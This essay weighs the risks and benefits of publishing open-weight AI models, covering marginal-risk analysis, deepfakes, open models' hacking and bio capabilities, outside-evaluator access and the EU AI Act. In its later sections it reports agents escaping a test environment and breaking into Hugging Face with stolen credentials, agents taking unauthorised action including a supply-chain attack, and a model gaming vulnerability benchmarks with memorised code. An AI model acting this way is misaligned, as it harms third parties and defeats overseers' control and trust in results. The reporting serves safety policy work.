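Few experts dispute that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, relies on open weights for some of its own safety research. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the loss of control as permanent. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly credit open-weight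 models with benefits, particularly for people with few resources, but warn that nobody can recall them and that their misuse is harder to prevent and trace.

How much harm this causes depends on what people could have done without the model.

### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If fraudsters would have stolen $100 million anyway and steal $104 million after a release, the marginal harm is $4 million. The method has six steps:

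1. Name the threat: who would use the model, to do what, and to whom.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist, such as laws, spam filters and software updates.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with closed models and with older tools like web search.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added harm.
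6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse skipped some of these steps. They worked through two examples in early 2024, and judged the marginal risk to be low for automatically finding software flaws and considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent.

The method misses cumulative harm when developers apply it to one release at a time. Suppose each new open model adds 10 percent to the harm people can do. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after eight releases the harm has more than doubled. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so each release also makes the next one look safer by comparison.

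### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a fake image or video that appears to show a real person naked or having sex. People made them long before Stable Diffusion. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace counted about 14,700 deepfake videos online, 96 percent of them pornographic. At the time, making a convincing one took some skill and patience.

Open image generators made it much easier to create deepfakes of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford, found almost 35,000 versions of these generators on public sites that people had fine-tuned to depict a particular person. They had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Ninety-six percent depicted women, some of whom had only small followings on social media. Many of the descriptions made clear that the versions were meant for making sexual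 images.

These figures don't show how many images people made or whom they harmed. Some people download the same model repeatedly, and some of the models had other uses. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated intimate images are a well-documented harm, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Still, the study is good evidence for the fourth step, because most of the big closed image generators refused such requests and their customers could not retrain them themselves.

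Existing defences mostly work after the damage has begun. A US law of May 2025 requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but by then a victim's whole school may have seen them. Websites can also stop hosting the models. Civitai, which hosted most of the models in the Oxford study, banned models of real people that month under pressure from payment companies. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

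Keeping a model's weights private does not protect against misuse if the developer doesn't make the model refuse harmful requests. Around the New Year of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. That count included images of people in swimwear, and the group did not establish how many images showed real people without their consent. X restricted the feature within weeks, after regulators in several countries objected, but regulators cannot get the same restriction applied to the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers.

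Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about sexual images therefore still looks right for open image generators as a group, but it is less clear for any new one. A new generator that is no better than existing ones adds little to misuse, since anyone who wants to make deepfakes can use those. A model that produced realistic video from a single photograph, on an ordinary computer, would add much more.

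### How far open models trail at hacking

Evidence about cyberattacks has changed a lot since 2024. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others needing more than ten years' experience. For each open-weight model, it looked for closed models with about the same success rate and counted the months between the releases. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models released four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was five months behind closed models with similar success rates.

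AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks. The main test required 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The networks also had no defenders.

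AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months in its tests of models from the first nine months of 2025. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, also compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Opus 4.6's, using its own tests.

Another AISI estimate, in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, helps to translate months into ability. AISI measured how long a hacking task, in hours of an expert's time, the best models could complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. If an open model is *m* months behind, the best closed models can then handle tasks longer by a factor of

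2^(*m*/4.7)

If the best open model could reliably do an hour of expert work, the best closed model could do roughly 1.8 hours' worth if the gap between them is four months, or 2.8 hours' worth if it is seven. The difference may now be larger, because models released since February have improved faster than the trend used for these estimates.

Price matters too. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. A criminal who tries the same simple attack on thousands of companies may care more about the lower price than about using a model that is a few months behind.

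### GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI would not predict whether open models would make similar gains. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August.

Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it could build complete, working attacks by itself. In September Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In Anthropic's tests it produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos Preview, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards but did not work on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that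 the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, but added that defenders can benefit from the model too.

Z.ai's own results suggest a wider gap on two tests of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The figures come from its model page, *GLM-5.3*, and from Baptista and Chen.

| Model | Who can get it | ExploitBench score | ExploitGym tasks solved in six hours (of 869) |
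|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, since June 2026 | 24.4% | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, since July 2026 | 32.2% | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, since August 2026 | 54.4% | 130 |
| Mythos 5 | Organisations that Anthropic has vetted | 78.0% | 247 |

The two companies used different tests, and Anthropic may have compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview, so both sets of results could be right. Even on Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was a big improvement on any model people could download before.

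Outside testers broadly agree with Z.ai's results. CAISI gave Kimi K3 the same ExploitBench score as Z.ai did, 32 percent, which is some reason to trust Z.ai's table. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The US government put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

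The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3's published weights on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. On a similar set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten. The newest closed models are therefore still far ahead at such attacks.

Irregular also found a reason to be cautious about high scores for finding flaws. It planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. A model that remembers the original program may spot what the testers changed, but that would not help it find a flaw that has been there from the start. Irregular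 has seen closed models do this too, so the problem affects scores for both open and closed models.

Z.ai did not immediately respond when reporters asked about Irregular's findings. Z.ai says on the model's page that the hacking ability emerged faster than expected as it scaled up training. The ability was less accidental than this suggests, since Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise security tasks. At the launch, Z.ai justified publication by arguing that small security teams and open-source programmers need advanced tools as much as the large organisations that Anthropic selects.

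All of these tests measure what GLM-5.3 can do. They are much stronger evidence of marginal risk than anyone had in 2024, but they do not measure how many real attacks occur.

### What a few months are worth

The effect of withholding one model depends mainly on how soon somebody else will publish one that is as good. If Moonshot AI had kept the weights of Kimi K3 private in July, attackers would have had to wait about a month for a better open model, because GLM-5.3 was coming anyway. Withholding GLM-5.3 would probably have delayed attackers longer, since no other open model was close to it at building attacks. Nobody knows how much longer, but the gap between open and closed models suggests months rather than years.

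A developer can say, often correctly, that holding back its own open models would achieve little. If every open developer acted on that reasoning, attackers would get each new ability a few months after the closed developers did. An agreement among all the leading developers would achieve far more than restraint by one, but there is little sign of such an agreement. In August, Axios described Chinese developers pressing ahead with open models that were better at hacking while some American developers slowed their releases.

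Closed developers may also be helping their rivals catch up. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of American models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If Graphistry is right, rivals can start catching up with a closed model as soon as its developer sells access to it.

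AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing for this purpose, and participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until programmers repair it and users install the repair. Let *N* be the number of flaws found at the start, *r* the number repaired each month and *L* the lag in months. The share repaired before attackers catch up is

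*r* × *L* / *N*

Suppose defenders find 10,000 flaws and repair 500 a month, a rate invented for illustration. They would repair 20 percent in time if the lag were four months and 35 percent if it were seven. If they repaired 1,500 a month, they would repair 60 percent in four months. Under these assumptions, repairing flaws three times as fast helps more than an extra three months of delay. But if nobody makes the repairs, withholding a model only postpones the same attacks.

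The argument does not apply to sexual deepfakes. A software company can use those months to fix a flaw before an attacker finds it, but nothing a teenager does in that time would prevent a classmate from misusing a photograph.

### Biological weapons

A model that helped someone start an epidemic could cause far more deaths than any hacking tool, but there is much less evidence about this risk than about hacking. Nobody can run a full test, because that would mean making a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such a weapon. Many of these safeguards, including filters on what users ask, stop working once people can run the model themselves.

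Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous a misuser could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained the model to be as capable as possible at hacking and dangerous biology. Even then it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk in both areas. In biology it was at most slightly better than open models already published by other companies. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing gpt-oss.

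This is a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses harmful requests, since anyone planning an attack would remove the refusals. However, OpenAI ran the test on a model it wanted to release, although outside experts reviewed its approach. People may also find better ways to train the model later, when OpenAI can no longer withdraw it. And comparing the model with existing open models makes each small increase in risk look acceptable.

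Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models did about as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. They remained poor at the dangerous material even after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of it, and resisted this tampering more than ten times as well as models with earlier kinds of safeguard.

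Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using dangerous information it is given later, for instance through a search engine. A much larger model might also work out some of what the developer removed. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful assistant, whereas much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming. Where filtering works, it is the most direct answer here to the objection to release, because users have no safeguard to remove.

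### Closed models are misused too

Supporters of publication can also point to misuse of closed models other than Grok. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used AI models, most of them closed, to plan attacks.

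These cases show that keeping a model closed does not prevent misuse, but they don't show that publishing it would add none. Anthropic noticed the attacks, closed the accounts and warned the victims, which Z.ai could not do for private copies of GLM-5.3. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, and misuse of open models could be rarer or just harder to detect.

### Defenders use open models

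There is also evidence that open models help defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models on tests of investigating attacks and finding flaws. A defender can also run it without sending confidential details of a break-in to another company.

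Nobody has yet shown that open models help defenders more than attackers. That would require counting the flaws people have repaired with these models and the attacks they have carried out with them, and neither count exists. Z.ai has promised to audit selected open-source programs and give their maintainers access to its model, which could help defenders.

### The danger of concentrated control

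Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk…* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, considers concentrated control the clearest argument for open models. If a few companies control the best models, they and their governments can decide who uses them and for what. The eight top models on one prominent ranking were all closed in October 2026. The American order that took two Anthropic models offline showed that users depend on such decisions.

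There is weaker evidence that publishing weights solves the problem of concentrated power. Open models give people an alternative if a company cuts them off, but only a few large organisations can train a competitive one. The dangers of concentrated power and cyberattacks are also difficult to compare, because nobody measures them in the same terms. This argument for open release is strongest for general abilities like writing, translation and programming. It gives little reason to publish detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, which a developer could filter out while still publishing the model.

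### Commercial interests

Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned about the risk of open models, and both sell access to closed models, so they would benefit if governments restricted free competitors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 within days by warning about open models whose hacking skills are close to the best, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that open models may carry a higher risk, though he wants testing for all powerful models, including closed ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more open American models, and his company sells the chips that people need to run them. Z.ai gives its weights away partly to win developers from American rivals.

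Z.ai and Anthropic both have a reason to rate GLM-5.3's hacking ability highly. Z.ai wants customers to believe that the model is excellent at security work, and Anthropic wants governments to believe that it is dangerous. The American and Japanese government tests are therefore more useful than either company's figures. Irregular is less independent than it may appear, because it also tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

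## Can outsiders examine AI systems as well without public release?

The misuse objection is to giving everyone a copy of a model. Examining a model may take only a few dozen skilled people, and a developer can give them access without publishing it. By late 2026 developers and governments had tried several such arrangements. This table compares their usual terms with those of open weights, though individual agreements vary.

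| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsiders? | What can they inspect? | Who can publish findings? | What can the developer stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Nobody, though the developer can ban customers | Outputs | The tester | Any account, or the whole service |
| Researcher access programme | The developer, from applicants | Usually outputs, with free or cheaper use | Usually the researcher, within the programme's terms | Admission and renewal |
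| Structured access to internals | The developer or an agreed intermediary | Internal computations, sometimes with fine-tuning | Depends on the agreement | Any kind of request it has not approved |
| Government institute | The government, with the developer's consent if testing is voluntary | Early versions and versions without safeguards | The institute, within its agreement with the developer | Access, if testing is voluntary |
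| Evaluators inside the company | The developer | Some unreleased models, training records and staff | The evaluators, after the developer has asked for redactions | Access, and publication of some findings |
| Gated or staged release | The developer | Whatever the developer has released so far | Recipients, within the licence | Later stages, but not the use of weights it has already handed over |
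| Open weights | Nobody | The whole model, but not necessarily its training data | Anyone | Nothing after release |

An API account is often the easiest way for someone with no connections and little money to get access to an AI model. According to Solaiman and colleagues' figures for early 2025, GPT-4 cost $30 per million output tokens. The $200,000 that a laboratory would have spent on chips to run Llama 3.1 405B would have bought more than 6 billion output tokens from GPT-4.

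### What an API leaves out

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that API access, which it calls black-box access, is not enough for a sound audit. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal computations, and the freedom to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers material such as the training data, the code and the developer's own test results.

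A tester with only black-box access has to look for faults by trying inputs, and can try only a tiny fraction of them. If *n* randomly chosen prompts cause no failures, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about

3 / *n*

A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would pass all 3,000 tests about 5 percent of the time, so the failure rate could still be that high after 3,000 clean tests. On a service that handles 100 million similar prompts a day, that would mean 100,000 failures a day. The calculation also applies only to prompts like the ones in the test, and somebody attacking the model will choose unusual ones.

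A tester with the weights can search more directly for prompts that produce harmful answers, by calculating how changing each word would affect the chance of such an answer. Fine-tuning can help show whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it. The training data may show where a fault came from, which makes it easier to fix.

The argument is strongest for audits meant to show that a model is safe. It is weaker for audits that look for faults, because a single working jailbreak proves that a fault exists, however the tester found it. In February 2026 AISI described an automated way to produce jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It relies only on whether the system blocked each attempt, so it works without the weights. But it produces a great many blocked attempts, and a developer that noticed them would normally ban the customer.

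### Looking inside without taking a copy

Several researchers have proposed ways to give outsiders deeper access to a model without releasing its weights. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager studied what access researchers need and suggested that developers offer a research API. A researcher might send a sentence and ask for the model's internal computations at a particular layer. The developer's server would check that the request was allowed, run the model and return the results. The researcher could also ask the server to fine-tune a copy of the model, test it and delete it. Shared facilities already do something similar for open-weight models, but the developer of a closed model would have to agree to take part.

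Andrew Trask, who founded the non-profit OpenMined, has worked on structured transparency, a related idea in which software and hardware let people learn an agreed fact from confidential data without seeing the rest. One tool is a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. A tester puts encrypted questions into the enclave, the developer puts in the encrypted weights, and only the model's score comes out. The enclave can produce a signed record of which files it ran, so the tester can check that the developer did not substitute a safer model.

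An enclave would protect the tester as well as the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Michael Osborne argued in 2025 that outside evaluation needs "mutual privacy", because a test loses much of its value once the developer has seen the questions. CAISI had to send private questions to outside cloud services, and an enclave could have kept them secret.

These methods suit questions that the tester can specify in advance. They work less well for exploration, because a researcher who notices something odd may need access that nobody has approved. Restricting access also protects little if others can rebuild the model. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether coding agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited information, because the answer affects how well such controls work.

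### Testers who risk a ban

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues describe how companies' terms of service discourage independent testing. The terms typically forbid bypassing safeguards or producing harmful material, but a tester may have to do both to find out whether the safeguards work. Researchers who break the terms risk having their accounts closed and being sued.

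The artist Reid Southen lost access to Midjourney after showing that the image generator would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Southen opened new accounts and continued, but a university researcher might be reluctant to do the same if it meant having to explain it to an ethics board or an employer's lawyers.

Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these no substitute for protection, because a company can favour applicants it expects to be friendly. They propose that companies promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for such work (a technical safe harbour). Universities or other independent bodies could vet the testers, and anyone who lost an account could appeal. Several hundred people signed an open letter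 supporting the proposal.

A second paper by Longpre and other researchers, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), deals with what happens after a tester finds a flaw. One example is a flaw in GPT-3.5, which sometimes revealed personal information from its training data when asked to repeat a word many times. Other companies' models might have the same flaw, but the finder has no standard way to tell all those companies. The paper proposes a common form for reporting flaws, reporting programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared centre that would pass each report to everyone affected.

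Companies have adopted parts of this. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that would defeat the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent on every test question. But OpenAI chose the participants and made them sign a non-disclosure agreement, so participants could get a fault fixed but not tell the public about it. That September, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far methods for reporting software flaws would work for AI safeguards.

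The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models after launch, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against good-faith testing or publication, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for. However, each company writes its own criteria for choosing the evaluators, and the promise not to retaliate may not protect an ordinary customer who finds a fault by accident.

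### How deep government testers can go

Government institutes can examine AI systems much more deeply than ordinary customers can, because some developers give them versions that customers don't get. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. OpenAI gave both institutes and three private groups early checkpoints of o3 as well as the version it was preparing to launch, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Britain's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years or so, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

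Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026 show how useful a special version of a model can be. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network with stronger defences than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI ran the models with their hacking safeguards disabled, which an ordinary OpenAI customer could not have done, so tests through the API might have made them look much less capable.

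Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs against a simulated network. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The model's success rate in this test is probably high, since a model that succeeded less than 78 percent of the time would have had under a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. The rate would be lower against a real company, because nobody was defending the simulated network and a setup error gave the model a head start.

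This measures a dangerous ability about as well as having the weights would, and OpenAI did not have to give the weights to anyone who might misuse them. AISI is also well placed to get faults repaired. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credits it with helping companies to fix weaknesses before people use their systems widely. An outsider who finds a fault in a published model often has no such contact with the developer.

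AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, though, so either company could decline to continue. Only OpenAI's models have been tested with Zero Energy so far, and AISI says it expects to test other companies' models. Anyone with enough hardware could run a comparable test on GLM-5.3 without asking Z.ai.

Restricting access to official testers does not guarantee containment either. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). In October AISI said it had changed the security of its tests and acknowledged that more remained to be done.

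### Why some evaluators want to work inside companies

Testing a nearly finished model can also come too late. OpenAI revealed in July that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The agents then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers and look for information they needed for a task. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the underlying problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

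Apollo, a non-profit that tests whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. For example, a company's monitoring may not cover every copy of a model that its staff use. An evaluator inside the company might discover this, but somebody who had only downloaded the weights could not, however well equipped they were.

In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Within weeks, OpenAI was in a public dispute about how its staff had dealt with one of those evaluators.

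### The dismissals and METR

OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation.

In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but it did not publish details.

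Korbak wrote that the reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, adds that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way. The three wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood at the time, and that none of them believed they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders.

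The other two dismissals seem to have had less to do with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruitment. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and, according to the letter, reported it within minutes. The three also denied leaking information about OpenAI's model designs to the press.

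Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing OpenAI's evidence. Both may be partly right, since people can break a new or unclear rule in good faith. Either way, the case shows a weakness in this kind of access, because METR needed OpenAI's employees to explain what had happened, and employees who fear for their jobs will probably explain less. A researcher with only a published model does not depend on those employees, but would not have learned much about the break-in.

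### What OpenAI's assessors can see and publish

The three researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR, but it did not. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work with the company.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will have six weeks from early December to judge whether OpenAI's internal tests would catch problems such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the internal computations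 of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's assessors will see far more of OpenAI's systems than any customer can. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, to unedited records of how models reasoned, and to many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce.

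OpenAI also keeps a good deal of control. Each member of Transluce's staff needs its approval, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report, although Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), don't let OpenAI request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

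The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. The public has no other way to learn about these models, and Apollo's argument for working inside companies is largely about them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the committee is willing to overrule the company's managers, this might lead to better oversight than a public report would, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it does.

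In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messaging system and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Those conversations are limited to staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

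Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The projects' first full reports will be a better guide to the assessors' independence than the terms are.

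### Gated, staged and tiered release

A developer can also widen access gradually, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and now does with closed models. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, to vetted experts. OpenAI also delayed public access to GPT-6 Astra after rating its hacking ability "Critical", according to Mathrubhumi (2026).

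A developer can stop expanding access to a closed model if its first users find a serious fault. Restricting access is much less reliable when users receive the weights, because any of them can pass on a copy. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them publicly about a week later. If each of 1,000 recipients had an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 percent. Giving the weights to more inspectors therefore raises the chance of a leak as well as the chance of finding a fault.

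In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. A developer would publish a model's weights only if there were credible evidence that people could manage its risks, and would otherwise withhold the weights or restrict access to them. They object to treating all open-weight models alike, since some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others. Under this scheme, a developer might release a small translation model to the public immediately, but might first give a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 to people who repair software.

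Deciding who judges the evidence is the hard part. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the industry has no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They also criticise Meta for publishing its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Tiers would work much better if a body independent of the developers assigned each model to one, but voluntary institutes like AISI lack that power.

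### What invited testers can miss

Invited testers can examine a model more deeply than most members of the public, but usually within limits set in advance. Suppose six evaluators, working independently, each have a 20 percent chance of finding any given flaw in the area they have agreed to examine. Together they have a 74 percent chance of finding it. If 40 percent of the flaws lie outside that area, they will find only 44 percent of all flaws on average, and even perfect evaluators would miss the 40 percent outside it. A thousand members of the public, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of finding any given flaw in the model, would find 63 percent on average.

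Those numbers are invented, but companies recognise the problem. After OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic wrote that "No single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Nobody would have invited Andres Freund to audit xz Utils, which he investigated because of a half-second delay, or asked the person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B to check the dataset.

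Outsiders can also find unexpected faults in models whose weights are not published. Millions of people already use these closed models in their own languages and jobs, and many could report a strange or harmful answer without seeing inside the model. Legal protection and a shared place to report faults would make their observations much more useful, with little risk of helping attackers. Researchers would still miss faults that show up only in a model's internal computations or training data, unless the developer gave them access.

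Invited testing is therefore a better choice than public release for a model with dangerous hacking or biological abilities. AISI can measure the danger with the safeguards off, and evaluators inside a company can study monitoring failures that the weights would not reveal. The case for publication is stronger when the danger is small and the developer has a reason to hide a fault, such as an inflated benchmark score or deliberate political censorship. An invited tester who finds such a fault may need the developer's permission to describe the evidence, and might not be invited back.

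## Do laws that favour open models get the transparency they expect?

Most outside testing of closed models depends on the developer's consent. The European Union's AI Act makes disclosure compulsory for general-purpose models, but it exempts many developers who publish their weights from part of that duty, on the theory that publication already makes a model transparent.

### What the EU exemption covers

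The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025.

| Duty | Who gets the information | Do exempt open models have to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on design, training, testing, data and energy use | The EU's AI Office and national regulators, on request | No |
| Documentation for companies that build the model into products | Those companies | No |
| A representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere | Regulators | No |
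| A policy for complying with copyright law | Nobody automatically | Yes |
| A summary of the training content | The public | Yes |

BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* says the Act favours open-source models because they can help research and innovation and ensure transparency. The Act's preamble treats a model as highly transparent if its developer publishes the weights and information about its architecture and use. It also acknowledges that an open release may reveal little about the training data or how the developer respected copyright, so developers must still meet their duties on both.

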